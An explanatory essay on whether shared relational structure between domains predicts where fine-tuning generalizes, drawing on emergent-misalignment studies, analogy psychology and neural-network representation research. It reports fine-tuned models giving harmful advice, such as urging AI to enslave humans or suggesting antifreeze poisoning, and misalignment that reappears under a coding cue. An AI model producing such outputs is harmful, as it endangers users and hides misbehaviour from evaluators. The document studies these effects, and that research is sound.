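# Does shared relational structure between domains predict where fine-tuning generalizes?

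## What does it mean for two domains to share relational structure?

Fine-tuning is the further training of a large language model (a neural network that produces text one word or piece of a word at a time) on a small set of chosen examples. Companies use it to adapt a general model to a particular job. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) gives the example of a medical model that learns to look for diagnostic markers in radiology scans. Fine-tuning often changes the model's behaviour outside that job too. A model that has learned to give bad medical advice may start giving bad financial advice, even though none of its training examples included a question about money.

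The psychology of analogy offers one possible explanation for where fine-tuning generalizes. Medicine and finance share little vocabulary, but in both an expert tells a less informed person what to do, and that person lives with the result. Fine-tuning in one domain may change a model's behaviour in another because the two share relations like these. The change may instead depend on shared topic, shared layout or similarity in the model's internal representations, or it may come from a general change in the model's character. Distinguishing these explanations requires definitions and a way to measure similarity.

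### Fine-tuning, transfer and spillover

A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which are millions to hundreds of billions of numbers arranged in matrices. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of them. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters this way. A cheaper method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It freezes the original weights and learns a correction to each chosen weight matrix W, in the form of two thin matrices B and A:

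$$W' = W + sBA$$

where s is a fixed scaling factor. A matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns holds 25 million numbers. At rank 32, B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows, so the two together hold 320,000 numbers, about 1.3% of the original. The pair is called an adapter, and a laboratory can train dozens of them for one model at modest cost. For that reason LoRA is common in experiments on how fine-tuning generalizes.

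When a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a vector (a list of numbers) for every word position, called the activation at that layer and position. Comparing activations can show what the model processes similarly, because when two prompts have similar activations at one layer, every later layer receives similar inputs.

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a prompt's domain from its task. The domain is what the prompt is about, such as medicine, finance or sport. The task is what the model has to do, such as advise, tutor, criticize or summarize. "Should I stop taking these tablets?" and "Summarize this leaflet about the tablets" have the same domain but different tasks.

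Transfer is a change in performance on one task or domain caused by training on another. It can be negative. Li and colleagues found that among sentiment classification, question answering and translation, training on one task could make a model worse at another, even where the two relied on many of the same internal components. Spillover is the transfer of a behaviour that the trainer did not intend to spread.

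### The insecure-code experiment

The best-known case of spillover comes from Jan Betley and colleagues, who posted their results in February 2025 and published them in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for simple code, such as a function that copies a file, and the assistant replied with code that contained a security hole. The assistant didn't warn the user, and nothing else in the data marked the code as insecure.

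The model fine-tuned to write insecure code did so more than 80% of the time, according to the journal's press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). It also gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. When asked for philosophical thoughts, it replied that AIs should enslave humans. When a user said she had had enough of her husband, it suggested baking him muffins laced with antifreeze. Betley and colleagues named this effect emergent misalignment, which means broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow flawed data.

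The 20% figure comes from eight questions that the team chose after the fact because the answers were interesting, as *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out. On the 48 questions the team had registered in advance, the rate was about 6%, which is the better guide to how far the behaviour spread.

In a talk, co-author Owain Evans described two control experiments that narrow down the cause (Evans (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*). The misalignment did not appear when the team replaced the insecure code with secure code. It was also essentially absent when the users in the training data gave a reason for requesting insecure code, such as a class on computer security.

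The second control changed the relation between user and assistant while keeping the topic and the assistant's replies the same. A user who asks for a vulnerable program and receives one has not been deceived. The two training sets looked nearly the same on the surface but had very different effects. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reported that Evans concluded that intention matters as well as the code. The control does not isolate relational structure, because the user's request also removes any sign that the assistant has a malicious character, and a change of character is one of the rival explanations.

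Betley told Quanta Magazine that the result was "a totally accidental finding". Before publication, the team asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising various experimental outcomes would be, and they rated the actual one highly surprising. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), a study from OpenAI, traces the surprise to a mismatch of descriptions. People describe the training as producing insecure code and its effect as being generally evil, and the first description gives no reason to expect the second. Evans closed his talk by asking whether anyone could predict such behaviour.

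Wang and colleagues later reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and obtained the same kind of misalignment from wrong advice in eight domains, including health, law and car maintenance. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that alignment fell after insecure-code training in two GPT models trained with full fine-tuning and two large Qwen models trained with LoRA, so the effect does not depend on one training method. Schreiber and Goldstein also reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open models they trained with rank-32 LoRA showed it in both of two runs. Those two models each had more than 200 billion parameters. Any forecast of where a behaviour will spread must therefore account for models in which it does not spread at all. Small features of the data also matter. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), differences in response length largely explained why a handful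 of good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model at once.

### Relations, and how to count the shared ones

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines an analogy as a likeness in which the same system of relations holds across different elements, whether or not the elements resemble each other. The psychologist Dedre Gentner supplied the vocabulary for this in her structure-mapping theory of analogy. In *Structure-Mapping* (Gentner, 1983), an attribute is a statement about one thing, such as LARGE(x), and a relation is a statement about two or more, such as COLLIDE(x, y). A higher-order relation connects other relations, as in CAUSE[COLLIDE(x, y), STRIKE(y, z)], which states that the collision caused y to strike z. In Gentner's simplest example, the analogy 3 : 6 :: 2 : 4 is no better than 3 : 6 :: 200 : 400, although 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200, because only the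 relation "twice as great as" counts.

The relational structure of a domain is then a set of elements together with the relations that hold among them. Take a doctor who advises a patient. There are three elements (doctor, patient, treatment) and, in a bare sketch, four relations:

1. The doctor knows more than the patient.
2. The doctor recommends the treatment.
3. The patient bears the cost if the treatment is wrong.
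4. The recommendation causes that cost.

The fourth is a higher-order relation because it links the second to the third. To compare this domain with another, we pair each element with exactly one element in the other domain and check which relations still hold.

| Medical advice | Financial adviser and client | Summary of a text for a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor knows more than patient | Holds | Holds: the summarizer has read the text |
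| Doctor recommends treatment | Holds, for an investment | Fails: the summary reports and recommends nothing |
| Patient bears the cost | Holds | Fails, if a summary calls for no action |
| Recommendation causes the cost | Holds | Fails: there is no recommendation |
| **Relations kept** | **4 of 4** | **1 of 4** |

Structural overlap is the share of relations that survive under the best such pairing. If R_A and R_B are the relations in the two domains and f is a one-to-one matching of elements, then

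$$\text{overlap}(A,B)=\max_f \frac{\left|\{\,r(a,b)\in R_A : r(f(a),f(b))\in R_B\,\}\right|}{|R_A|}$$

The overlap is 1 for the financial adviser and 0.25 for the summary. *Fair evaluation of global network aligners*, which compares programs that match one biological network to another, uses the same measure and calls it edge correctness.

These counts are only an illustration, because the four relations were picked by hand and a different choice would give different numbers. For instance, a bad summary does harm the reader it misleads, and accepting that would raise the second score to 0.5. Adding "the doctor examines the patient's body" would lower the first. The measure is also asymmetric, because it starts from one domain's relations and counts how many hold in the other. A domain whose only relation was "one party tells another something" would overlap completely with almost any conversation.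 *Unified Alignment of Protein-Protein Interaction Networks* describes the same problem in networks, where a small, sparse network can score well when it is aligned with a dense region of a large one. Scoring overlap in practice therefore requires rules for choosing the relations and a correction for size.

Askin and colleagues note that some prompts give a model little opportunity to misbehave. A model can answer a question about a risky investment with a plausible but harmful recommendation, but it can hardly write a harmful summary of a mathematical passage that still makes sense. If a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice also gives bad financial advice but still writes harmless summaries, the reason could be that medical and financial advice share relations, or only that summaries offer less opportunity for harm.

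### Four kinds of likeness

Surface similarity is likeness in words, objects or topic, and it can be complete even when the relations differ. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (Griffiths and Musolesi, 2026) gives the example of "the dog bit the child" and "the child bit the dog", which use the same words with the roles reversed. A language model first looks up a fixed vector for each word, which yields the same set of vectors for both sentences. Only later layers, which combine information across positions, can represent who bit whom.

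Two domains are relationally similar when the relations within them form similar patterns. Structural overlap is meant to measure this similarity. The doctor and the financial adviser are relationally similar, though they share few surface features.

Format similarity concerns the shape of a prompt or an answer, such as whether it looks like code, how long it is, and what instructions come before it. It should be considered separately because models can be very sensitive to it. Evans reported that the insecure-code models gave more misaligned answers when the same free-form questions were put in a template resembling the coding prompts from training. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a GPT-4o model fine-tuned first on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless behaviour. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to the eight standard questions, but it showed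 substantial misalignment on two of them when an instruction about coding was placed in front. The questions were the same, so a change in their topic or in the relations within them can't explain the difference.

Representational similarity is similarity between the model's activations on different prompts. Unlike the other three, it describes how the model responds to the prompts, and any of the other three may produce it. Two prompts may have similar activations because both mention tablets, both ask for advice, or both end in a question mark. A successful prediction from representational similarity therefore wouldn't show what the model was responding to.

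### Measuring likeness inside a model

The basic measure is cosine similarity. For two activations x and y it is

$$\cos(x,y)=\frac{x\cdot y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}$$

where the numerator multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and the denominator multiplies their lengths. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Representational distance is usually one minus this number. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96, and the distance is 0.04. To compare two domains, one can average the activations over many prompts from each and take the cosine of the averages.

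Cosine similarity shows whether two things sit in the same direction. It says nothing about whether two groups of things have the same internal arrangement, which is closer to what an analogy requires. Neuroscientists developed representational similarity analysis (RSA) for comparisons of this second kind. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, set out the steps. For n items, record the activity pattern that each one evokes. Compute the dissimilarity of every pair, for example as one minus the correlation r of the two patterns or as the straight-line distance between them, and enter the results in an n-by-n matrix D. Do the same for the second system. Then correlate the two matrices, preferably by rank:

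$$D_{ij}=1-r(x_i,x_j),\qquad \text{RSA}(X,Y)=\rho\,(D^X,D^Y)$$

where ρ is a rank correlation, taken over the entries above the diagonal. *Representational geometry* explains the attraction of this method. Nobody has to work out which neuron in one brain corresponds to which neuron in another, because the comparison runs between matrices of distances.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) rests on the same idea. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for comparing neural networks. Put the activations for n items in the rows of a matrix X, put those from the second system in the rows of Y, and subtract from each column its mean. In its linear form,

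$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where the subscript F means the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) offers a helpful reading: CKA is itself a cosine, taken between two tables of pairwise similarities. Rotating all the activations of one system together, or stretching them all by the same factor, leaves the score unchanged.

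A small invented case shows how the three measures can disagree. Suppose that activations have only two entries.

| Medical element | Activation | Financial element | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | (−1, −2) | Adviser | (2, −1) |
| Patient | (2, −2) | Client | (2, 2) |
| Treatment | (−1, 4) | Investment | (−4, −1) |

The financial triangle is the medical one turned by ninety degrees, so the distances within each domain are the same (3, 6 and 6.7, in the same order). RSA, using those distances, and CKA both equal 1, even though the cosine between each medical element and its financial partner is 0, which by itself would suggest that the domains have nothing in common.

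Pairing the doctor with the investment and the treatment with the adviser instead reverses the order of the distances. RSA falls to −1, and CKA falls to 252/684, or about 0.37. Both measures therefore depend on how the items are matched. Usually the matching is already given, because the same examples pass through two networks or through one network at two times. Griffiths and Musolesi, for instance, compared small models before and after fine-tuning and found CKA as low as 0.25 to 0.49 in the deeper layers, while early layers stayed stable. Two domains have no examples in common, so the researcher must decide which medical prompt goes with which financial one. Structural overlap requires the same one-to-one matching. A high score then shows that the model arranges the matched items alike, but it does not show that the model does so because it represents the relations between them.

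Small samples can also make CKA misleading. In the invented case, there are six ways to pair the three elements in one domain with the three in the other, and the average CKA over all six is 0.66. Someone who tried only one pairing could mistake a score that high for evidence of shared structure. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) warns that the standard estimate can be too high for finite samples, and describes a corrected version in which a value near zero means no more agreement than expected by chance.

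### A claim that could turn out false

With these definitions the idea becomes testable. Let p₀(B) be the rate at which a model shows some behaviour in domain B before fine-tuning, and p_A(B) the rate after fine-tuning on domain A. The transfer from A to B is

$$T(A\to B)=p_A(B)-p_0(B)$$

The claim is that structural overlap between A and B, measured before training, predicts T better than surface similarity does on held-out pairs of domains, meaning pairs that weren't used to build the predictor. Without held-out pairs, a researcher could adjust the list of relations until the overlap scores fitted known results. The comparison with surface similarity is needed because, as the OECS entry notes, the two kinds of similarity tend to occur together in ordinary life. A predictor based only on shared words would therefore often appear to measure shared relations.

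The informative cases are those in which the two disagree. Suppose that someone trains a model on bad medical advice. Surface similarity predicts that the damage will show up more in summaries of medical texts than in advice about pensions, and structural overlap predicts the reverse. (An experimenter would still have to allow for the smaller room for harm in summaries.)

T is harder to measure than its formula suggests. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's good behaviour, so Schreiber and Goldstein compare each insecure-code model with a matched model trained on secure code, and count only the difference. The rate also depends on the evaluator's choices. Askin and colleagues have a second model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and call an answer misaligned when its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is above 50. Other studies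 use different thresholds. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that models with similar overall rates can differ markedly in which behaviours have changed.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models, trained on medical, financial and sports data, with 168 prompts from outside their training domains and eight answers to each. The overall misalignment rates were 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3%. These rates show that the behaviour spread, but testing whether it followed shared relations requires a separate rate for each pair of training and test domains.

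## What does research on human analogy lead us to expect?

Psychologists have long studied a similar problem by teaching people a solution in one domain, testing whether they use it in another, and varying what the two domains have in common. Shared relations matter a great deal once a person compares two cases, but they matter less to whether the person thinks to compare them.

### Structure-mapping theory

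Structure-mapping theory describes an analogy as a mapping from a familiar domain (the base) to the one that needs explaining (the target). Gentner proposed that people making this mapping discard the attributes of objects, try to preserve the relations between objects, and favour relations that form a connected system. The matching is also one to one, as in the overlap score.

"The atom is like the solar system" pairs the nucleus with the sun and the electrons with the planets. People don't infer from this that the nucleus is yellow like the sun, because colour is an attribute rather than a relation. The sun attracts the planets and is more massive than they are, and the planets revolve around it. All three of these relations carry over to the atom. "Hotter than" does not carry over, although it is also a relation between the sun and the planets.

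Gentner explained the difference by the systematicity principle: people are more likely to map a relation that belongs to an interconnected system than one that stands alone. In the solar system, the connections come from the laws of motion and gravity:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_s m_p}{R^2} = m_p a_p = m_s a_s$$

where F is the force between sun and planet, m_s and m_p are their masses, a_s and a_p their accelerations, R the distance between them and G a constant. The same force acts on both bodies, so the lighter one accelerates more, which is why the planet revolves around the sun. If the planet were the more massive of the two, the sun would revolve around the planet. Similar equations hold for the atom, with electric charges in place of masses in the force law. Temperature appears in neither set.

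This principle reveals a weakness in the simple overlap score, which gives every relation equal weight. Suppose we list five relations for the solar system: distance, attraction, revolution, greater mass and greater heat. All but greater heat also hold in the atom, so the overlap is 0.8, even though the missing relation doesn't weaken the analogy. A score closer to Gentner's theory would give more weight to relations connected by higher-order relations. For medical advice, the causal link between the recommendation and the patient's loss would count for more than the doctor's greater knowledge.

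Later experiments support the preference for connected systems. In one, described in *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer* (Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus, 1993), people read an analogy that allowed two predictions about the target, and they chose the one connected to relations the two domains already shared. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) reports general agreement that people align similar relations and match objects by their roles.

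### The radiation problem

The best-known experiments on analogical transfer use a puzzle devised by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has a stomach tumour that doctors cannot operate on. Strong rays would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in their path, and weak rays would affect neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they are strong enough to destroy tissue only where they meet. Only 2 of Duncker's 42 participants found it, and both had been prompted.

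In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) had students first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. The roads are mined so that a large force would set off the mines but a small group would not. The general divides his army into small groups, which converge on the fortress along different roads. All ten students who read this story and were told to use it as a hint proposed converging rays, compared with none of the ten who read no story.

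Other students read versions in which the general solved the same problem differently. Among those who read that he dug a tunnel under the mines, 80% proposed operating on the patient or inserting a tube, compared with 43% of everyone else, even though the puzzle ruled out an operation. An analogy can therefore carry over bad solutions as well as good ones, and the bad ones are what matter for spillover.

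How closely the story matched the problem also mattered. In a second experiment, 76% of students who read the fortress story found the converging solution, compared with 8% of those who read nothing. A story about a parade, with a similar setting and solution but a less similar problem, had an intermediate effect.

Even the fortress story doesn't match the radiation problem perfectly. The army corresponds to the rays, but the mines would destroy the army, whereas the rays would destroy healthy tissue. Gick and Holyoak point out that this mismatch disappears when both problems are described more abstractly, as ones where a direct attack at full strength is impossible. Structural overlap therefore depends on how detailed the descriptions of the two domains are, as well as on which relations they include.

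### Noticing that a story applies

The students in those experiments knew that the story was relevant. To test whether students would notice this on their own, Gick and Holyoak had them memorize the fortress story along with two unrelated ones, supposedly for a test of recall. With a hint that one of the stories might help, 11 of 12 students (92%) solved the radiation problem, compared with 3 of 15 (20%) without the hint. The two groups had recalled the fortress story equally well, so forgetting cannot explain the gap. Most of the students without a hint had failed to notice that the story applied.

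In this line of work, about 10% of people solve the problem with no story, about 30% solve it after reading one, and roughly another 50% solve it after a hint (Pedone, 2001).

Gick and Holyoak found in 1983 that two stories helped more than one when people described what the stories had in common. Catrambone and Holyoak tested whether the comparison itself was responsible in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer* (1989). Their students read about the general and about a fire chief who has a circle of people throw buckets of water at a blaze all at once. Among students who wrote down how the two stories were similar, 47% solved the radiation problem without a hint, versus 16% of those who read both stories but did not compare them.

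| What people read | Study | Solved before a hint | Solved in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated story | Gick and Holyoak | 10% | 10% |
| One relevant story | Gick and Holyoak | 43% | 76% |
| Two relevant stories, not compared | Catrambone and Holyoak | 16% | 74% |
| Two relevant stories, compared | Catrambone and Holyoak | 47% | 68% |
| The same, then 30 minutes on another task | Catrambone and Holyoak | 11% | 71% |
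| The same, then a week's delay | Catrambone and Holyoak | 7% | 47% |

The groups had between 10 and 37 members, so small differences between rows mean little. The 43% for one story, against 16% for two, comes from a separate experiment with a different procedure. FORRT's *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one independent replication of the 1983 work, from 2023, which confirmed that adding a verbal statement to a pair of stories improved transfer.

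The last two rows show that unprompted transfer was fragile. Spending half an hour on a social psychology questionnaire reduced it to the level expected with no story, although most people could still use the stories when told to. Other experiments in the series found a sharp drop after a change of context, even with no delay. Catrambone and Holyoak raised transfer after a week, but only by combining several aids. They used three stories instead of two, asked detailed questions about the relevant parts, and reworded the radiation problem to emphasize a feature it shared with the stories.

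### Access and mapping

These results suggest that analogical transfer has at least two stages. People recall an earlier case (access) and then match it to the present one (mapping). Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus tested whether the two stages depend on different kinds of similarity.

Thirty students read 32 short stories. In one, a hunter shoots at a hawk with featherless arrows and misses. The hawk gives the hunter some feathers, and the grateful hunter promises never to shoot at hawks again. About a week later the students read new stories and wrote down any old ones that came to mind. All the new stories contained events like those in the originals, but they differed in what else they shared:

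- **An analogy** kept the causal plot and changed the characters. A country attacks its neighbour with badly aimed missiles, the neighbour offers to sell it computers, and the attacker promises peace.
- **A surface match** kept similar characters and changed the plot. An eagle gives feathers to a sportsman in return for a promise, and the sportsman later shoots it with an arrow that carries them.
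- **An events-only match** changed both the characters and the plot.

The students also rated how soundly one could draw conclusions about one story from the other.

| Type of match | Original stories recalled | Soundness, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Surface match | 78% | 2.80 |
| Analogy | 44% | 4.40 |
| Events only | 25% | 2.74 |

Similar characters raised recall by 53 percentage points over the events-only stories, and a shared causal plot raised it by 19. Soundness depended almost entirely on the shared plot. Across the story pairs, recall and soundness were essentially uncorrelated. In a further experiment, people could pick out the structural match when offered a choice, so they had stored the plots even though the plots did little to remind them of the stories.

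Gentner and colleagues modeled this pattern with a two-stage process called MAC/FAC ("many are called but few are chosen"). A crude search first retrieves many stored cases, and a structural comparison then selects among them.

The size of the surface advantage is uncertain. Gentner and colleagues cite an experiment by Holyoak and Koh in which surface and structural similarity affected access about equally. There too, only structural similarity affected whether people could carry out the mapping.

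Expertise changes what people treat as similar. When Chi, Feltovich and Glaser asked people to sort physics problems in 1981, novices tended to group them by visible features, such as springs or inclined planes, while experts grouped them by the principle needed for the solution, such as conservation of energy. *Role of Analogical Reasoning in the Induction of Problem Categories* cites this study among the evidence that success often depends on representing a problem as an expert would. Surface likeness can still mislead experts. Gentner and colleagues describe Laura Novick's study of mathematicians, in which both experts and novices often began by recalling a misleading problem that looked similar, though the experts rejected it more quickly.

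### How often does far transfer happen?

Far transfer is transfer between domains that look very different, and psychologists disagree about how common it is. Those who think it is rare point to results like the 20% and 7% above. Gick and Holyoak also cite a study of two river-crossing puzzles with closely related structures, in which solving one helped people with the other only when the experimenters explained how the puzzles corresponded. *Reviving inert knowledge* (Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2009) likewise concludes that people often fail to recall relevant cases in new contexts.

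However, Wharton, Holyoak and Lange (1996) found in three experiments with complex stories that remote analogies did influence what people recalled. Hayes and Simon found transfer between differently worded versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. The psychologist Mark Keane has argued that laboratory studies may underestimate people's ability to notice analogies, because participants often know too little about a domain to recognize a good one. Scientists have also drawn famous analogies, such as the planetary model of the atom, but we have no record of the ones they missed.

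Much of this disagreement is about what to count. Wharton and colleagues found that remote analogies can influence recall, but most people still miss most of them. Recall was 44% for analogies and 25% for events alone, which is consistent with both points. Far transfer does seem to occur, but in most of these experiments only a minority of people managed it without help.

### Language models and unfamiliar alphabets

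Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?*, compared children, adults and language models on analogies between strings of letters. In "a b : a c :: j k : ?", for example, the second letter moves one place along the alphabet, so the answer is "j l". The researchers posed such problems in the Latin alphabet, then in the Greek alphabet to test near transfer, and finally with a list of symbols to test far transfer. The relation "comes next" works the same way in any ordered list.

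Children and adults generalized easily to the unfamiliar alphabets, but the language models did not. The models' success with Latin letters therefore depended partly on the letters themselves. Newer models may do better. The study also tested the models through prompts, without changing their weights, so it is only indirect evidence about fine-tuning.

The people in this study did much better at far transfer than those who were given the radiation problem. One likely reason is that they solved letter puzzles one after another and didn't need to recall a story from a different setting.

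### Predictions for fine-tuning

The human results support different forecasts depending on which stage of analogy fine-tuning resembles. If it works like mapping after a hint, structural overlap should predict transfer well. If it works like unprompted recall, surface similarity should better predict where the behaviour appears.

Context should also matter. People stopped using the stories after the setting changed and resumed when someone pointed to them. Similarly, the insecure-code model misbehaved again when a coding instruction preceded the question, although the cause may be quite different.

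The comparison experiments also suggest that varied training data should make a behaviour generalize further. Examples of bad advice about medicine, cars and law share less surface content than examples about medicine alone, so what they have in common is closer to the bare relation between adviser and client. However, people gained little from two stories unless they compared them, and it is unclear whether fine-tuning does anything equivalent to comparison.

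All of these forecasts assume that a model generalizes somewhat as a person does, which we have good reason to doubt. A person who solves the radiation problem by analogy recalls the story of the general, matches the general to the doctor, and works out a similar plan. Fine-tuning involves no such steps. Each training example shifts the weights slightly, and the model uses the altered weights to process every later prompt. A model trained on bad medical advice can therefore give bad advice about pensions without recalling a medical example.

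The difficulty people have in recalling analogous cases may therefore not limit models, and behaviour could spread much further than the human results suggest. It could also spread without the model matching relations, if training makes it careless or malicious in general. Shared relations can guide the spread only if the network represents something like "an expert recommends a course of action" in the same way for medical and financial prompts, so that training on one also changes how the model handles the other.

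## Do neural networks represent relations apart from the things related?

A network could store information about doctors and financial advisers in separate places, even if the relations in the two domains matched closely. Since the 1980s, researchers have looked for representations of relations that don't depend on which people or objects they connect, first in networks with a few dozen units and more recently in language models with tens of billions of parameters.

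### Two family trees in one network

A network can represent a concept as a pattern of activity over many units. Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, pointed out that, as a result, changing the weights to store a new fact about one concept also changes the network's output for other concepts with similar patterns. Earlier demonstrations had relied on researchers choosing suitable patterns by hand, and Hinton wanted the network to find its own.

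The training data described two families, one English and one Italian, with 12 members each. The family trees had the same shape, so every English person had an Italian counterpart. The network received a person and a relationship and had to produce the right person. For example, given Jennifer and "father", it had to produce Andrew. Each person had a separate input unit, so at the start no two people were more alike than any other two. Both families shared the layers of hidden units between input and output.

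Hinton described how a hidden unit could store a regularity instead of a single fact. Suppose a unit becomes active whenever the first person is old and the relationship links people of the same age, as "husband" does in these families. The unit can then signal that the answer is also an old person. If the network learns enough about a newcomer to represent her as old, it will predict that her husband is old too.

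*Analogies Emerge from Learning Dynamics in Neural Networks* (Lampinen, Hsu and McClelland, 2017) reports that Hinton's network came to represent counterparts in the two families similarly. Such representations can let a network correctly answer questions about facts left out of its training.

### How hidden units come to align

Hinton's two families still shared some inputs, because the same input units stood for "father" or "aunt" in both. Lampinen and colleagues removed this overlap. In their simplest task, the network receives one of four letters and has to output the letters that can come before it in a word. R can follow P or D, and L can follow P or S. In the Greek half of the task, ρ can follow π or δ, and λ can follow π or σ. The two halves have the same pattern but no inputs or outputs in common, and the only units they share are a layer of four hidden units.

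Learning went through a fairly regular sequence:

1. After about 75 passes through the data, the network gave every input the same answer, which was the average frequency of each output letter.
2. After about 140 passes, it had separated the alphabets. For either Latin input it produced 1 for P, 0.5 for D and S, and 0 for all the Greek letters.
3. It then learned to tell R from L and ρ from λ, and had solved the task by about pass 400.

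The alignment begins once the network has separated the alphabets. Suppose one hidden unit, because of its random starting weights, responds positively to R and ρ and negatively to L and λ. When the input is R, the output for D is too low and the output for S is too high, so training strengthens the unit's connection to D and weakens its connection to S. When the input is L, the errors and the unit's activity both have the opposite sign, so the connections change in the same direction. The Greek inputs have the same effect on the connections to δ and σ. The unit's positive activity now raises both D relative to S and δ relative to σ, which makes R and ρ counterparts.

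This creates some cross-talk, since R now slightly raises the output for δ, which should be 0. At first, the total squared error for R still falls. With outputs of 0.5 for D and S, it is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. If those outputs move to 0.6 and 0.4 while the outputs for δ and σ move to 0.1 and −0.1, it drops to 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.34.

Whether the alignment lasts depends on the network. In a purely linear network, which only multiplies and adds, the cross-talk eventually becomes pure error, and training removes it along with the alignment. Lampinen and colleagues also trained a network with a rectifier on its outputs, a function that turns negative numbers into zero. This network can keep the alignment by pushing the outputs for the wrong alphabet to zero or below. In a typical solution, R produces −1 for σ, which the rectifier then turns into 0. Before the rectifier, the differences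 between letters match across the two alphabets:

| Input | Output for D minus output for S | Output for δ minus output for σ |
|---|---|---|
| R | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 − (−1) = 1 |
| L | 0 − 1 = −1 | (−1) − 0 = −1 |
| ρ | 0 − (−1) = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| λ | (−1) − 0 = −1 | 0 − 1 = −1 |

R and ρ have the same differences, and L and λ have the opposite ones. The network computes one distinction for both alphabets, and the rectifier zeroes out the half that doesn't apply.

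About 75% of runs ended this way. The other 25% showed no sign of shared structure, which is possible because four hidden units are enough to learn each input separately. With two hidden units, the network can solve the task only by using the analogy, and a linear network cannot solve it.

Lampinen and colleagues then returned to Hinton's two family trees and gave each its own input units for relationships, so the English "uncle" and the Italian "zio" had separate units. They trained the network 100 times and split its first layer of weights into components. In every run, at least one component gave counterparts in the two families more similar weights than chance would explain. If the matches had been accidental, about 54% of runs would have had no such component.

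A second way to match these family trees is to flip one from left to right and swap the genders. The networks seemed to learn parts of both matchings. The overlap score defined earlier uses only the best pairing of elements, but training does not force a network to learn only one.

Lampinen and colleagues also offer an answer to the dispute over far transfer in people. They distinguish fast, explicit analogy, which Gick and Holyoak's students needed for the radiation problem, from slow and possibly unconscious analogy. They cite experiments by Day and Goldstone in which people spent time interacting with a simulated system and then transferred what they had learned to one that looked different. Fine-tuning is closer to the slow kind, so the low rates of unprompted transfer in the story experiments are a poor guide to how well it generalizes.

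### Analogy in small transformers

Language models are transformers, networks in which each word position can retrieve information from earlier positions through a mechanism called attention. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, trained small transformers on an artificial world of 20 entities in two categories of ten. In the first category, the relation from each entity to each of the others has a randomly chosen label. The second category has the same pattern of labels, so if label 57 links entity 1 to entity 2, it also links their counterparts in the second category.

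The training data contained these facts, two-step combinations of them, and nine-tenths of the correspondences between categories. Each correspondence consisted of an entity, a special symbol f and the entity's counterpart. The researchers tested whether the transformer could complete the remaining tenth. The transformer first memorized the training data, then learned to combine facts in new ways, and only later completed the missing correspondences.

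This last ability depended heavily on the conditions of training:

- **Number of labels.** It appeared with 10,000 different labels but not with 100. In some settings with 1,000, it appeared and then vanished.
- **Known correspondences.** It failed to appear when the researchers held out 90% of them.
- **Weight decay**, a penalty on large weights. Moderate values of 0.01 and 0.1 made it appear earlier, and a value of 1 prevented it.
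- **Size.** Networks with activations of 64 numbers almost never acquired it. Those with 128 or 256 did so more often, and at 512 it became harder again. Adding layers made it worse, although larger networks were consistently better at combining facts.

Minegishi and colleagues traced the ability to two changes inside the network. Each entity has an embedding, the vector with which the network first represents it. During training, the embeddings of counterparts moved closer together, and the two categories took on the same geometric arrangement. Performance on the missing correspondences improved only after most of this movement. Meanwhile, the position of the symbol f came to attend more strongly to the entity before it and to add that entity's vector to its own:

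$$e_{\text{counterpart}} \approx e_{\text{source}} + f$$

The same vector therefore worked for every pair, including pairs absent from training. The researchers found a similar pattern when they gave Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters a small puzzle of this kind in the prompt. The counterparts moved closer together from layer to layer, and the probability of the correct answer rose at about the same depth.

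The artificial task provides more help than ordinary text would. It states most of the correspondences outright, while documents rarely include statements such as "a doctor is to a patient as an adviser is to a client." Both categories also use the same labels. Each category has only 90 relations, so when labels are drawn from a set of 10,000, few occur twice in the same category. A label therefore nearly identifies the pair it links, and the network can find counterparts by matching labels. This may be why the ability disappeared with 100 labels, many of which would have been reused.

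### Similarity first, attributes second

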